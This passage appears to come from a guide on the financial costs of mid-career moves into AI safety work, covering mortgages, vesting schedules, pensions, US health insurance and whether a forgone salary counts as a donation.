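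Oddly, an engineer in an open-ended job can count the salary even though the employer could end the job next month. On the rule's wording, a researcher with two guaranteed years of funding can't count that income unless there is good evidence that it will continue. The salary from a three-year post counts only if the loan begins by the first day of the job. For CAISI's appointments of up to four years, the salary would count only if the loan began in the first year.

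When a mortgage lender relies on a job offer, Fannie Mae requires it to use the monthly pay in the offer letter. A senior associate who leaves a law firm for a $150,000 job therefore can't use the old $595,000 income to qualify for a mortgage based on that offer. Buying the house before looking for a new job avoids this rule, but the family will still have to make the payments from the lower salary.

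British lenders set their own policies on fixed-term employment contracts. A borrower who is up to date with payments can usually take a new deal from the same lender without another income check, but moving house, borrowing more or changing lender normally means showing the new employment contract. People whose fixed-rate mortgage deal will end during a fellowship may want to ask beforehand what their lender would accept.

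### Two people who joined the same employer

Cameron Holmes and Jim Chapman both joined MATS, which trains people for AI safety research through mentoring, in the first half of 2025. They had very different amounts of financial flexibility.

Holmes, a former director of product management at Coalition Greenwich, part of S&P Global, had two young daughters and had spent more than a decade building software products for finance. With his wife's support, he kept his full-time job while exploring AI safety work for 18 months and took a BlueDot course in the evenings. At one stage he had applied for ten openings without getting an interview. In January 2025 he became a research manager at MATS in London, and he has since moved to a similar job on UK AISI's alignment team.

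Holmes took a substantial pay cut to move to MATS, which his family managed by agreeing in advance on the lowest income they needed. He also insisted on stability and ruled out short-term and grant-funded roles. This left him fewer openings and may have lengthened the search, but he was still earning, so he could search in the evenings without drawing on his savings.

Chapman was a 57-year-old urban planning consultant with 30 years of leadership experience when he began moving into AI safety, and he could have retired within a year. He describes having a reduced workload at his existing job, no immediate need for another, a supportive family, and enough money for courses and travel (Chapman, 2025). Between late 2023 and December 2024, he spent about 740 hours on the career change, including around 140 individual conversations.

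He also had time for work that Holmes would have turned down, including temporary paid work for the Centre for Effective Altruism and six months as the unpaid, part-time chief operating officer of a small research group. Three of the references for his MATS application came from activities he took up during the career change, and only one vouched for his skills as a planning consultant. Between January 2024 and April 2025, he sent 51 applications and received 50 rejections. He became MATS's operations director in June 2025.

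Chapman's 740 hours amount to less than five months of full-time work at 40 hours a week, but finding the job took about a year and a half. Much of that time went on waiting for vacancies and decisions, and resigning wouldn't have shortened the wait. Going 18 months without the main salary would cost the couple in the earlier example £84,000. Employers paid for some of the sample tasks they set, but the amounts were small. In early 2025 Chapman earned $1,510 for 27 hours of tests.

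Both men kept some income while they searched, and neither could have finished within a 12-month runway. Their cases also suggest that a pay cut doesn't get steadily harder or easier to afford with age. A 57-year-old whose children have left home may need less household income than a 42-year-old with the same salary and two children in nursery.

### What other experienced candidates reported

Successful moves are more likely than failed ones to become public stories. The 2026 interview study whose participants averaged 15 years of experience gives a better view of people who were struggling. The interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to enter AI safety, and seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists.

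Three interviewees said they could afford the change themselves but knew others attempting it who couldn't. Three had won transition grants or paid fellowships. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. One person who had successfully moved said the grants were a good idea in principle, but hard for outsiders to understand and apply for. The interviewers concluded that unpaid and badly paid entry work favours people with savings, family support or independent wealth.

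Seven of the 18 had reached a point where continuing to invest in the move no longer felt sustainable. Money was one reason. Another was that employers often rejected candidates without useful feedback, so they couldn't tell whether more effort would help. The study has no separate count of people who stopped because they ran out of money, so that group is at most seven of the sample, and possibly far fewer.

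The study's evidence on household finances comes only from the candidates, because its findings from the hiring side are mostly about applications and screening. Most of the candidates came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers, and people with a frustrating experience had more reason to respond. The study also missed anyone who decided not to apply after checking the salaries against their budget. These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody can say which is larger. Even in a random sample of 18, seven such answers would be compatible with a true share of about 20% to 60%. The interviewers also didn't separate people who had already found work from those still looking.

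The study shows that financial constraints stop some capable people from entering the field, and other accounts support this. One generalist trying to enter the field wrote that their career mentor was leaving it because of family obligations and the need to earn. Selecting for people who can withstand uncertainty, which some people think is partly appropriate in a field with few donors, also favours those with more savings or lower expenses. The renter with £40,000 can last four months longer than the couple with the same amount, however committed they are.

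### Does debt change the work people choose?

Interviews can't show how many people would have chosen differently with fewer financial commitments. Economists have more directly tested how student debt affects such choices, by comparing similar people who owed different amounts.

*Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice* (Field, 2009) used a lottery at New York University's law school that assigned applicants one of two aid packages with the same monetary value. Some received a loan that the school would repay if they went into public-interest law, which includes work for charities and legal aid. Others had their tuition paid from the start, but had to reimburse the school if they chose a different career. Under either package, graduates would owe nothing if they went into public-interest law but would have to pay if they joined a corporate firm.

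Students who got tuition assistance went into public-interest law about a third more often than those who got the loan. Because the two kinds of aid were worth the same, Field attributes the difference to a dislike of being in debt. Part of the gap may instead reflect who came to the school, since students who learned the lottery result before enrolling were about twice as likely to enrol if they had won tuition assistance.

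*Constrained After College* (Rothstein and Rouse, 2007) studies the effects of student debt at a wealthy, highly selective American university that replaced the loans in its financial aid packages with grants, in stages that began in 1998 and 2001. Average debt among students who needed aid fell from about $15,500 in the classes of 1999 to 2001 to less than $3,500 in the classes of 2005 and 2006. The researchers compared students with similar family finances who graduated under different loan rules, and used students without aid to account for changes in the job market.

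An extra $10,000 of debt reduced graduates' chance of taking a job in a nonprofit, government or education by 5 to 6 percentage points. About 17% of graduates took such jobs, so the drop was roughly a third. Teaching and other education jobs accounted for more than half of the drop. The extra debt also raised starting salaries by about $2,000, but the evidence for this is weaker, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.10.

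These effects are surprisingly large. Student loans amounted to only about 1% of a typical graduate's lifetime earnings, so in the standard economic model they should hardly affect the choice of job. Repaying $10,000 over ten years at 6.8% interest costs $1,380 a year, and $2,000 of extra salary taxed at 33% leaves $1,340. Graduates with more debt appear to have chosen jobs that paid almost exactly enough extra to cover the repayments.

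The two main possible explanations are that graduates dislike debt, as Field's lottery suggests, or that they can't borrow against the higher salaries they expect later. Rothstein and Rouse lean towards the second because of their donation data. Debt had little effect on the gifts that final-year students promised the university, but it seemed to reduce what they gave after graduating. Students who disliked debt should have been able to predict that drop, whereas difficulty getting credit could have surprised them. The donation effects were small and imprecise, so this is only weak evidence. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *A focus on schools*, Rothstein gave the example of someone who has borrowed $20,000 for college and so can't borrow as much for a car or a home.

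In the State Bar of California's 2019 *California Law Student Survey*, 49% of the 416 students who had started law school intending to do public-interest work had changed their minds, rising to 57% among those in their third year or later. Students overwhelmingly saw debt as an obstacle to such careers, but some who changed their minds probably did so because they found they preferred other kinds of law. *Student Loans and Labor Market Outcomes*, a 2026 conference paper, links higher interest rates on student loans to longer working hours and higher earnings. Graduates who faced higher rates were also less likely to be self-employed or to work in small firms. This is relevant to AI safety because many of its nonprofits are small, and working on an individual grant is close to self-employment.

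The direction of these results probably carries over to people in their forties, but the size doesn't. A fall of 5 percentage points for every $10,000 of debt would imply a fall of 200 points for someone with a $400,000 mortgage, which is impossible. Homeowners can also sell or rent out the house. People in their forties usually have more savings and better access to credit than new graduates, so if difficulty borrowing explains the results, debt should affect them less. If the explanation is instead that people dislike debt, savings may not help much, and some families will turn down jobs they could afford to take.

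Older workers have constraints that few of the students had, such as paying for a nursery or supporting a parent. The students were also choosing between first jobs rather than giving up half of an established income. Student debt can make the move more attractive for some Americans, because under a federal scheme, payments made while working full-time for a qualifying nonprofit count towards cancelling the rest of a federal student loan after ten years.

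Mortgage renewals in Britain could provide a better test. Two otherwise similar engineers may have fixed-rate mortgages that end in different years, so one faces a large rise in payments while the other doesn't, for reasons unrelated to their interest in AI safety. Comparing how often people in each position leave for lower-paid work would show how much mortgage payments deter such moves.

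## Pensions and unvested shares lost on leaving

A household that can live on the new salary may still lose a large sum when its main earner resigns. Employers often delay part of a senior person's pay to discourage them from leaving, and some pensions favour people who stay until they retire. The losses range from a few thousand pounds to more than a million dollars, and can depend heavily on the date of leaving.

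### Choosing a date to leave

The engineer in the earlier example had shares worth $2.4 million, vesting in equal parts over four years. In many such grants, nothing vests until the first anniversary, a rule known as a cliff, and the rest then vests in instalments every three months. If her grant worked this way and the share price stayed steady, her loss would depend on the month she left.

| Leaves after | Vested | Lost | Next instalment |
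|---|---:|---:|---|
| 11 months | $0 | $2,400,000 | $600,000 in one month |
| 12 months | $600,000 | $1,800,000 | $150,000 in three months |
| 23 months | $1,050,000 | $1,350,000 | $150,000 in one month |
| 24 months | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $150,000 in three months |
| 36 months | $1,800,000 | $600,000 | $150,000 in three months |
| 47 months | $2,250,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 in one month |

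If she left after 11 months, she would lose $600,000 that one more month of work would have secured. The later instalments are smaller, but $150,000 is still about a year's pay at many policy nonprofits. Vesting normally stops on her last working day, not the day she gives notice.

Large technology companies usually grant more shares every year, so an employee who waits for all their shares to vest may never be able to leave without losing some. Some people conclude that the lost shares are only a matter of timing and shouldn't affect the decision.

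To test this, suppose the engineer also receives a new $400,000 grant at the end of each year, which vests in equal annual installments over the next four years.

| End of year | Shares vesting that year | Unvested shares lost by leaving |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | $600,000 | $2,200,000 |
| 2 | $700,000 | $1,900,000 |
| 3 | $800,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 4 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 5 and later | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

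The claim is right from the end of year four. Whenever she leaves after that, she will lose $1 million in unvested shares, so waiting doesn't reduce the loss. Each extra year brings her $400,000 in shares, but that is her normal pay for a year's work.

The claim is wrong before then. She gets $1.7 million in shares in years three and four, but only $800,000 in any two years after that. If she leaves at the end of year two, she misses an unusually well-paid period and can't make up for it by staying longer in a later job. A rising share price can have the same effect. If the shares have tripled in value since the original grant, the last $600,000 of that grant is now worth $1.8 million, while the company will probably base her next grant on its current pay scales.

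### Bonuses, partners' capital and tenure

Banks often hold back part of a bonus for several years and cancel it if the employee resigns. Suppose the bank director from the earlier comparison, whose bonus averages $400,000, gets 60% in cash and the rest in three equal yearly payments. If he resigns the day after bonus day instead of the day before, he receives an extra $400,000 ($240,000 in cash and $160,000 released from earlier bonuses), but he still loses $320,000 in deferred pay. A rival bank would often replace that money to recruit him, but a charity rarely could. Some banks let employees keep deferred pay if they leave for a government job, so he should read the terms of his awards before choosing between a nonprofit and a government institute.

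A law firm partner's capital is usually safer, because the firm normally returns it when the partner leaves. Repayment can take a year or more, though, so a partner with $400,000 in the firm can't count on it to pay the mortgage during six months of study. Many partners borrow their capital from a bank, and they may have to repay the loan before the firm returns the money.

Tenure protects a professor's income until retirement, although it has no cash value. The professor in the earlier comparison would earn $40,000 more a year at the midpoint of FAR.AI's salary range. Suppose the new job has a 30% chance of ending after two years, and that if it does, the professor earns $60,000 a year less than the old university pay for ten years. The expected loss is $180,000, or four and a half years of the raise. Some universities allow a year or two of unpaid leave, which would remove most of this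 risk, so it is worth asking for leave before resigning.

### Two kinds of pension

A defined benefit pension promises an income for life, calculated from the member's pay and years of work. In a defined contribution pension, such as an American 401(k), the employer and employee pay into an investment account, and the income depends on how much they contribute and how well the investments do. People who leave either kind after any required minimum period usually keep what they have built up, but they lose what they would have added by staying.

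The last fifteen years before retirement count differently in an invested pension pot and in a promised-income scheme. If someone works from 27 to 67, their pay keeps pace with inflation, and their investments grow 4% a year faster than inflation, contributions from the last fifteen years supply about 21% of the final pot, because earlier money has had longer to grow. Doubling contributions in those years raises the share to 35%. In a promised-income scheme based on average pay over the whole career, the last fifteen years of steady pay supply 37.5% of the pension, the same as their share of the 40 years.

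A final-salary scheme gives the last years even more weight, because late pay rises also increase the pension from earlier years. The Civil Service Pension Scheme's *What is alpha?* gives the example of Anna, a civil servant who had built up 20 years in an old final-salary scheme by 2015. On her salary then of £15,000, those years were worth a pension of £3,750 a year. By 2025 her salary had risen to £25,000, and the same 20 years were worth £6,250. If she had left in 2015 and prices had risen by 1% a year, the £3,750 would have grown to only about £4,140. Leaving would have cost her about £2,100 a year for life, on top of the pension she would have earned in those ten years.

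The British civil service stopped members building up further benefits in its older pension schemes in March 2022, according to the *Civil Superannuation annual account 2024 to 2025*, and most other British employers have also moved away from final-salary pensions. Many American state universities still base pensions on pay in the last few years of work. A professor in such a scheme who leaves at 52 can lose far more than one with a 401(k)-style account, even if both universities contribute the same amount.

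### What UK AISI's pension is worth

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is unusual among AI safety employers in offering a pension that promises an income in retirement. It contributes 28.97% of base pay only. At level 5, base pay is £61,620 out of a full salary of £105,000 to £115,000, so the contribution is £17,851 a year, or between 15.5% and 17% of the full salary.

Employer contributions cover the cost of the whole scheme rather than going into a pot in the employee's name, and they "do not equate to how much pension you have accrued", according to the Civil Service Pension Scheme's *alpha contributions explained factsheet*. Members of alpha, the scheme for new civil servants, earn a pension each year equal to 2.32% of that year's pensionable pay, and this pension rises with prices. If only the base counts as pensionable, a year at level 5 adds about £1,430 to the employee's annual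 pension. Five years would add about £7,150 a year in today's money, payable in full from 65 or state pension age, whichever is later. On the lower base in UK AISI's June advert, each year would have added £83 less.

According to the Civil Service Pension Scheme's *Contribution rates*, an employee at this level also has to contribute 7.35% of her pay, which is about £4,530 a year. *Civil Service Pension Scheme (Great Britain) 2024 Actuarial Valuation Results*, by the scheme's actuaries, Dunsire and Watts (2026), puts the cost of the benefits members will build up from 2027 at 26.8% of pay. For a level 5 employee that is about £16,500, so after her own contribution the pension is worth roughly £12,000 a year to her. That is about 11% of a £110,000 salary, well below the 16% implied by the employer's contribution.

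The gap exists because employers and members currently pay in more than the new benefits cost, partly to make up an earlier shortfall. In April 2027 the employer's rate will drop to 22.32%, and the valuation requires no change to members' benefits. The institute's yearly contribution for this employee will then fall by about £4,100, but her pension will build up as before. Anyone who compares jobs by adding the employer's contribution to the salary will wrongly count this drop as a pay cut.

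If UK AISI's level 5 pension is valued at £12,000, it is worth only slightly more than GovAI's, which is £10,350 (10% of a £103,500 salary), even though GovAI's contribution rate is about a third of UK AISI's. The £12,000 is uncertain because it depends on how heavily the actuaries discount income that members will receive decades from now. Dunsire and Watts estimate that lowering the discount rate by a quarter of a percentage point would raise the required employer contribution by 5.2% of pay.

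A year in the scheme is worth more to an older employee, who has less time to wait for the income. The Government Actuary's Department's *Added Pension for alpha members* (2019) lists what members pay to buy extra pension at each age. An extra £1 a year from age 68, with a pension for a surviving partner, cost about £11 at 45 and £14.70 at 60. At those prices, the £1,430 of annual pension earned in a year at level 5 would be worth about £15,800 to a 45-year-old and £21,000 to a 60-year-old, before subtracting their own contributions. The prices may have changed since 2019, but they should still rise with age.

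The scheme also pays a pension to a member's partner and dependent children if the member dies after at least a year of service, and members who become permanently too ill for their job can apply to draw their pension early, according to the Civil Service Pension Scheme's *Pension Choices, alpha or partnership*. A freelancer would have to buy insurance for similar protection.

People who leave within two years are offered a refund or a transfer to another scheme instead of a pension from alpha. This could affect anyone on a contract like the 12-to-24-month post the institute once advertised. Civil servants can instead choose partnership, a pot-based scheme whose benefits they keep after only one month, according to *Pension Choices* (2023), a guide from the defence ministry's equipment agency, DE&S. The employer contributes even if the employee pays nothing, and matches employee contributions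 of up to 3% of pay. Partnership may well be the better choice for someone who expects to leave after a year. UK AISI warns that benefits may differ for people on secondment or consulting contracts, so they should ask about both schemes.

### A pension pot, or no employer pension

METR offers a 401(k) pension and matches employee contributions dollar for dollar, up to 8% of salary. On the lowest technical salary of about $286,000, the match is worth up to $22,900 a year. Federal law limits what a worker under 50 can contribute to a 401(k) in 2026 to $24,500, so METR's highest-paid staff can't get the full 8%. At some American employers, matching contributions vest over several years, so an applicant who expects to stay only briefly may want to check the vesting terms.

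American nonprofits don't have to contribute to employees' pensions. British ones do, but the legal minimum is 3% of a limited band of earnings, or about £1,320 a year for a well-paid employee. A self-employed grant holder gets no pension contribution unless the grant includes money for one.

Ten years without good employer contributions can reduce a pension substantially. Suppose three people each earn $200,000 a year from age 45 to 55, save the same amount themselves, and retire at 67. One has an employer that contributes 8% of salary, one has an employer that contributes 3%, and the third is a grant holder with no employer contribution. The table shows what the employer's contributions from those ten years would be worth at retirement, in today's money, if they arrive at the end of each year.

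| Employer's contribution | Growth of 2% a year above inflation | 4% | 6% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8% ($16,000 a year) | $222,000 | $308,000 | $424,000 |
| 3% ($6,000 a year) | $83,000 | $115,000 | $159,000 |
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |

At 4% growth, the grant holder would retire with $308,000 less than the person with the 8% contribution. The grant holder would have to save an extra $20,500 a year between 55 and 67 to catch up. If the gap came in the last ten years before retirement instead, the loss would be $192,000, because the missing contributions would have had less time to grow.

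Many people on a tight budget would also stop their own pension saving. If the grant holder had been saving $16,000 a year and stopped for the ten years, the total shortfall would double to about $615,000. A 12-month grant has a much smaller effect, since missing one $16,000 contribution at age 45 would reduce the pot at 67 by about $36,000. Grant applicants can ask for pension contributions in their proposed budget.

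### Health insurance in the United States

Most working-age Americans with private health insurance get it through an employer, who usually pays most of the cost. Workers contribute an average of $7,471 a year towards family cover, according to *Workers Now Pay $7,471 on Average Annually for Family Health Coverage* (2026), a survey by the health policy research group KFF. With the employer's share, the cost averages $28,303, according to KFF's *Private Insurance*. A family that kept the same cover without an employer would pay about $20,800 more a year.

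Many people who resign can keep their old employer's health plan for up to 18 months if they pay the whole premium and a small fee. For a family, the average premium would take about 45% of a typical $63,000 BlueDot transition grant. A single person would pay much less, as the average full premium for one person in the same survey is $9,804 (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Employer-sponsored health insurance family premiums now average over $28,000*).

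Moving to another employer with good insurance costs far less. METR offers medical, dental and vision cover, so someone who moves there straight from a technology company may only have to meet a new deductible, the amount patients pay before insurance contributes. But the quality of cover varies. KFF found that family premiums are a particular burden for workers at firms with fewer than 200 employees, and most safety nonprofits are that small. An applicant with a family should ask what share of the family premium the employer pays, because a difference of several thousand dollars can cancel out a modest raise.

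Economists use the term "job lock" for staying in a job to keep its health insurance. It is hard to measure because jobs with insurance tend to be better in other ways, such as pay and pensions. The Incidental Economist's *Job Lock Lit Review* (2014) describes a 2008 analysis in which workers insured through their employer stayed 16% longer and were 60% less likely to quit than those insured elsewhere. Some of that difference probably comes from the other advantages of their jobs.

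Madrian, in *Employment-Based Health Insurance and Job Mobility*, used a better comparison. With data from 1987, she compared how often people with high and low medical costs left their jobs, and checked whether the difference was larger among those with employer insurance. If insurance keeps people in jobs, the effect should be strongest for those who need the most care. She concluded that job lock reduced the number of people who quit.

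Other researchers have had mixed results. Gruber and Madrian reviewed 18 papers, of which six found statistically significant evidence of job lock, six found no significant effect, and six were mixed or impossible to assess, according to The Incidental Economist's *Job lock*. The economist Holtz-Eakin argued in *Job-lock* that people may have overstated the problem.

The older results may also overstate the effect today. Madrian studied a time when a new insurer could refuse to cover an existing illness, which federal law has banned in nearly all new plans since 2014. A sick engineer can now change employers without losing coverage for her condition, though she may have to change doctors. For people leaving to study or live on a grant, the main obstacle now is the price of insurance.

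The evidence is most consistent for older workers. Nearly all studies on retirement found that employer health insurance makes people less likely to retire, according to The Incidental Economist's *job lock conclusion*. Most Americans become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, at 65. A 60-year-old lawyer with enough savings to work on AI safety unpaid would still have to pay for five years of insurance, unless a partner's employer covers them.

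## Whether a pay cut counts as a donation

Someone who gives up $200,000 a year to work at a safety nonprofit may feel they are already giving that amount to the cause. If they are right, they have less reason to donate from their smaller salary, and charities with underpaid staff cost more to run than their accounts show. But the worker could have stayed in the old job and donated the difference, which might have done more good.

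### The argument and its hard cases

The argument that forgone pay is a gift has three premises:

1. The worker could earn more elsewhere.
2. The employer would have paid more if the worker had insisted.
3. The money saved goes to the same cause, or to something equally good.

All three hold in the simplest case. A nonprofit has budgeted $250,000 for an engineer, she asks for $200,000, and it spends the other $50,000 on computing for her project. Apart from tax, the result is the same as if she had taken the full salary and donated $50,000 back.

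Now suppose the nonprofit would never have offered anyone more than $200,000. The engineer used to earn $400,000, so she has taken a large pay cut, but the nonprofit saves no money by hiring her instead of someone else. It benefits only if she does better work than the second-choice candidate would have. A shop that sells a charity a $400 laptop for $200 has helped it by $200 only if the charity needed a laptop that good. Similarly, the engineer's market pay reflects what her work is worth to a technology company, which may be more or less than it is worth to the nonprofit. A cash donation costs the donor about as much as the charity receives, but the pay a worker gives up can be very different from what the charity gains.

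A worker who would have left her old job anyway gives up less than her old salary suggests. For example, an exhausted senior associate earning $595,000 might be about to take a $250,000 job in a company's legal department. If she joins LawAI for $150,000 instead, she forgoes $100,000, not $445,000. Chapman, the urban planner who became MATS's operations director, could have retired within a year, so he may have forgone no pay. And if a pay cut counts as a donation to the cause, a professor who gets a 22% raise at FAR.AI is presumably taking money from it, which few people would say.

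The money saved may also go somewhere the worker wouldn't have chosen. Jeff Kaufman's *Passing Up Pay* (2022) noted that when an employee accepts less, a large funder that would have covered the difference can spend it on other grants. Kaufman was comfortable with that because he generally liked those funders' choices. Peter Hartree replied that he had stopped taking reduced pay at a well-funded effective altruism organisation mainly because of this problem. He used the extra pay to back individuals whom other funders might miss.

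### Kaufman's voluntary salary reduction

Kaufman, a software engineer, left Google in 2022 for a nonprofit, where he works on detecting engineered pandemics. He doesn't work in AI safety, but he has published unusually detailed accounts of his pay and donations. His tax argument starts with a couple whose employers are willing to pay them a total of $300,000. They can take it all and donate half, or accept lower salaries and donate nothing.

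| | Donate half | Accept less pay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Salaries | $300,000 | $130,000 |
| Donations | $150,000 | $0 |
| Taxes the couple pay | $51,000 | $31,000 |
| Taxes the employers pay | $22,000 | $9,000 |
| **Left for the couple** | **$99,000** | **$99,000** |

The couple live equally well either way, but the lower salaries save their employers $183,000 including payroll tax, which is $33,000 more than the couple would have donated. This is because American donors can deduct gifts for federal income tax, but not for Social Security and Medicare taxes. Kaufman's figures also include a Massachusetts income tax with no deduction for donations. The state has allowed one since 2023, which would shrink the advantage by about $7,500. The advantage would be smaller still for a single high earner, because Social Security tax applies only to about the first $184,500 of pay in 2026.

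To get the tax advantage, an employee has to give up control over the money. Someone who waives pay and then tells the employer which charity should receive it may still owe tax on it.

Kaufman first reduced his salary in January 2025. He and his wife, Julia Wise, were donating half their income and thought they were drawing on savings. When he checked, they were $9,000 richer after inflation than when he left Google. He asked for $15,000 a year less, a 10% reduction (Kaufman, 2025, *Voluntary Salary Reduction*). Besides the tax saving, he liked the idea of putting his own money into a project he was asking others to fund.

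He didn't want voluntary reductions to become a norm. The organisation that can best use someone's skills often isn't the one that can best use extra money, and he thought people should be free to choose where they give. He was especially worried that social pressure would push junior staff and people without much savings into reductions they couldn't afford. In 2022 he had described how this might happen. Funders could start to treat waived pay as a sign of confidence in an organisation, which would give its managers a reason to pressure employees to accept reductions. Someone who took a reduction might look disloyal if they later asked for full pay again, and a mortgage lender would count only their reduced salary.

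In August 2025, Kaufman increased his pay reduction to $135,000 a year, after his salary had risen and Wise's employer had stopped allowing voluntary reductions. This was 75% of his pay, which implies a full salary of about $180,000, of which he received $45,000. Few people with a mortgage and three children could copy him. The couple had savings from his years at Google, and tenants in their house paid them $4,800 a month.

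The arrangement lasted about six months. Kaufman (2026), in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, says he went back to full pay because he wanted more flexibility in where he gave. His employer had also become much better at raising money, and as a charity it could draw on funds that were unavailable to some other projects he wanted to support. Daniel Eth had argued in reply to the 2022 essay that small gifts to political campaigns may be worth more than waived pay, because the law caps what any one person can give and so large donors can't fill the gap. In October 2025, Kaufman and Wise gave $14,000 each to the congressional campaigns of Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, the state legislators behind AI safety laws in New York and California.

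Kaufman's public ledger in *Donations* lists $61,000 of forgone salary for 2025 and $22,500 for early 2026, but he leaves both out of the totals. He also doesn't count the pay cut he took when he left Google.

### Forgone pay in estimates of cost-effectiveness

Christoph Hartmann, who founded an AI productivity app, thinks charities and donors should count a pay cut as a donation. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he imagined a charity that saves a life for €3,000 in donations and whose staff together accept €100 less than market pay. He credited the staff with 100/3,000, or about 3%, of the life saved, and the donors with the other 97%. A commenter pointed out that the full cost is €3,100, so the staff's share is 100/3,100, or 3.2%.

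The amounts can be much larger at a small charity. Another commenter described organisations with budgets of $300,000 to $500,000 whose two founders each take $30,000 to $40,000 instead of a market salary of $80,000 to $100,000. If the budget is $400,000 and the founders forgo $110,000 between them, the full cost is $510,000, and the charity looks about 28% more cost-effective than an identical one that pays market salaries. Hartmann had heard from a founder who was losing this comparison to a competitor, and he called it a race to the bottom. The commenter suggested that evaluators use standard market rates for senior staff, whatever they are paid, and treat the difference as a donation.

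Some commenters rejected Hartmann's argument that an employee on full for-profit pay has no share in the impact because the donors have paid for all of it. One argued that people who choose this work increase the supply of labour, which lowers what charities have to pay everyone, so even a worker on the going rate saves donors money. Another pointed out that several people can each be necessary for the same result. If a charity would collapse without its donor and also without its volunteers, the donor and the volunteers each account for all of its impact, so their contributions add up to more than 100%.

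Others thought a charity should pay whatever salaries produce the most good per euro, and that it may as well benefit if people will work for less. Hartmann replied that his main point was about the estimates and that charities could keep paying low salaries.

His proposal is most useful to a donor thinking about growth. If the charity with the underpaid founders wants to double in size, its new managers may insist on $90,000 each, and an estimate based on $35,000 salaries would then be wrong for them. The forgone pay belongs in the estimate for a larger charity, whether or not anyone calls it a gift. A donor deciding whether to fund the present team for one more year can reasonably use the amount the charity will spend, provided the founders can afford to stay.

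### Whether it counts towards a giving pledge

Giving What We Can runs the best-known pledge in effective altruism, a promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. People who leave better-paid jobs for a nonprofit still owe the percentage they pledged, according to Giving What We Can's *How does working at a nonprofit or charity change my pledge?* An engineer whose salary drops from $400,000 to $200,000 would therefore owe $20,000 a year instead of $40,000. If the $200,000 pay cut counted as a donation, she would not have to donate any cash while she stayed in the job.

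Waived pay can count, though. In *Ask Giving What We Can anything, all week*, a 2024 online discussion, Adams informally gave two conditions. The pledger must believe the employer is at least as good a use of the money as any other charity. The money must also be pay they would have received for their current job and could start receiving again at any time. Someone with a contract for $100,000 who tells the employer to pay only $90,000 would meet the second condition, but someone who never asked for $100,000 would not, even if they are confident they could have negotiated it. The post *consider earning less* says readers can report a voluntary pay cut as a donation, but that is only true if the cut meets both conditions.

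One participant argued that a person who turns down a salary of $2X for an important job at $X is already giving away close to $X. Luke Moore of Giving What We Can replied that counting this would make the pledge depend on guesses about careers people might have had. He also wanted to keep the habit of regular giving. His concern about guesses gets stronger with time. An engineer's last payslip is good evidence of what she gave up in the first year, but after ten years nobody knows whether she would have been promoted or laid off.

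The rule can be hard on a household with little to spare. The couple with two children in the earlier example were already £4,100 short on an £85,000 salary, and a tenth of that salary is another £8,500. Because the pledge covers a lifetime, they could give less now and more later. They could also take a trial pledge of 1% to 10% for six months to five years. Giving What We Can accepts that people may resign from the pledge if it stops them from doing more valuable work. Kaufman also worried that someone considering a move from $400,000 to $200,000, who is in effect already thinking about donating half their income, might refuse the job if others expected them to give up even more.

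### Taking the job or earning to give

What the pay cut is called matters less to the engineer than whether she would do more good by moving or by staying at $400,000 and donating. Under the simple tax system used earlier, with its top rate of 40%, the nonprofit job leaves her $140,000 to live on. If she can deduct donations in full, she could stay, give away $200,000 a year and have the same amount left. If 8 percentage points of the 40% rate are taxes that donations don't reduce, she could give about $176,000. With no deduction, she could give only $120,000.

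Let V be the value of her yearly work at the nonprofit, W the value of the next candidate's work, and D the donation she would make by staying. All three are in dollars, so V is the largest donation that a well-informed supporter would give up to have her work for a year. If both candidates would cost the nonprofit the same salary, moving does more good when

V − W > D

The table shows how much better than the next candidate she has to be.

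| Value of the next candidate's yearly work | If she would donate $200,000 | If $176,000 | If $120,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $250,000 | 80% better | 71% better | 48% better |
| $500,000 | 40% better | 35% better | 24% better |
| $1,000,000 | 20% better | 18% better | 12% better |

If the nonprofit has no acceptable second candidate, it also saves the $200,000 salary when she doesn't take the job, so her work has to be worth more than $400,000. If there is a second candidate who would do something else useful, she needs a smaller advantage over him. For example, if he would add $100,000 of value in another safety job when she takes this one, her work needs to be worth only $100,000 more than his, instead of $200,000.

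How much better she must be than the other candidate also depends on how much she would actually donate. If she would give a tenth of either salary, she would donate only $20,000 a year more by staying, and she could make up for that by being 4% better than a candidate whose work is worth $500,000. Few people on $400,000 live on $140,000 and give the rest away. Kaufman and Wise are an exception. They gave an average of about $277,000 a year from 2018 to 2021 and $77,000 a year in 2023 and 2024, so his move reduced their donations by roughly $200,000 a year, the same as the engineer's. Kaufman considers the move well worth the cost because he sees many projects that need dedicated people more than money.

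The case for donating can be stronger for older specialists, because they are often at their peak earnings and have fewer years left to learn a new field. When Chapman described his search, a commenter suggested that a 57-year-old with decades of specialist knowledge was a perfect candidate for earning to give, and that donating would achieve more than years of job applications. Chapman agreed that donating might well do more good, and sooner, but he was somewhat burnt out in his old job and wanted to be personally involved.

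Another commenter defended Chapman's choice, arguing that AI safety has too few people with extensive leadership experience. An extra $200,000 is small next to the roughly $1.85 billion that Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give in 2026, while a good chief operating officer could make a grant of several million dollars far more useful. Kaufman also expects people who have made money in the AI boom to give more soon, which would make a specialist's donations less important in later years.

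Even with leaders scarce and money plentiful, whether a senior person does more good by moving or by donating depends on the size of the pay cut. A law firm partner earning $1.4 million who could live on LawAI's $150,000 salary might be able to donate around $1 million a year, enough to pay six senior scholars. The partner would have to be exceptional to do more good as one scholar, unless LawAI had the money for six and couldn't find them. A finance manager earning $250,000 who could get a raise by running a nonprofit's operations wouldn't have to donate less after moving, and would only need to be better than the next candidate.

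The hiring manager can judge more easily than a candidate how the candidate compares with that person. Someone with an offer could ask the manager how large a donation would make up for hiring the second choice instead. The manager may exaggerate the figure to avoid losing a recruit, so an answer below $200,000 would be a good reason for the engineer to stay in her current job. She can also keep that job and continue donating while she applies elsewhere, so a long search need not reduce her donations.

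## The case that lower pay selects committed staff

Some members of the effective altruism movement think safety nonprofits should pay less than their staff could earn elsewhere, because modest salaries put off applicants who don't care much about the mission. Economists call such a change in who applies for or accepts a job a selection effect. If this effect is large, raising salaries to attract senior engineers and lawyers could make the staff worse.

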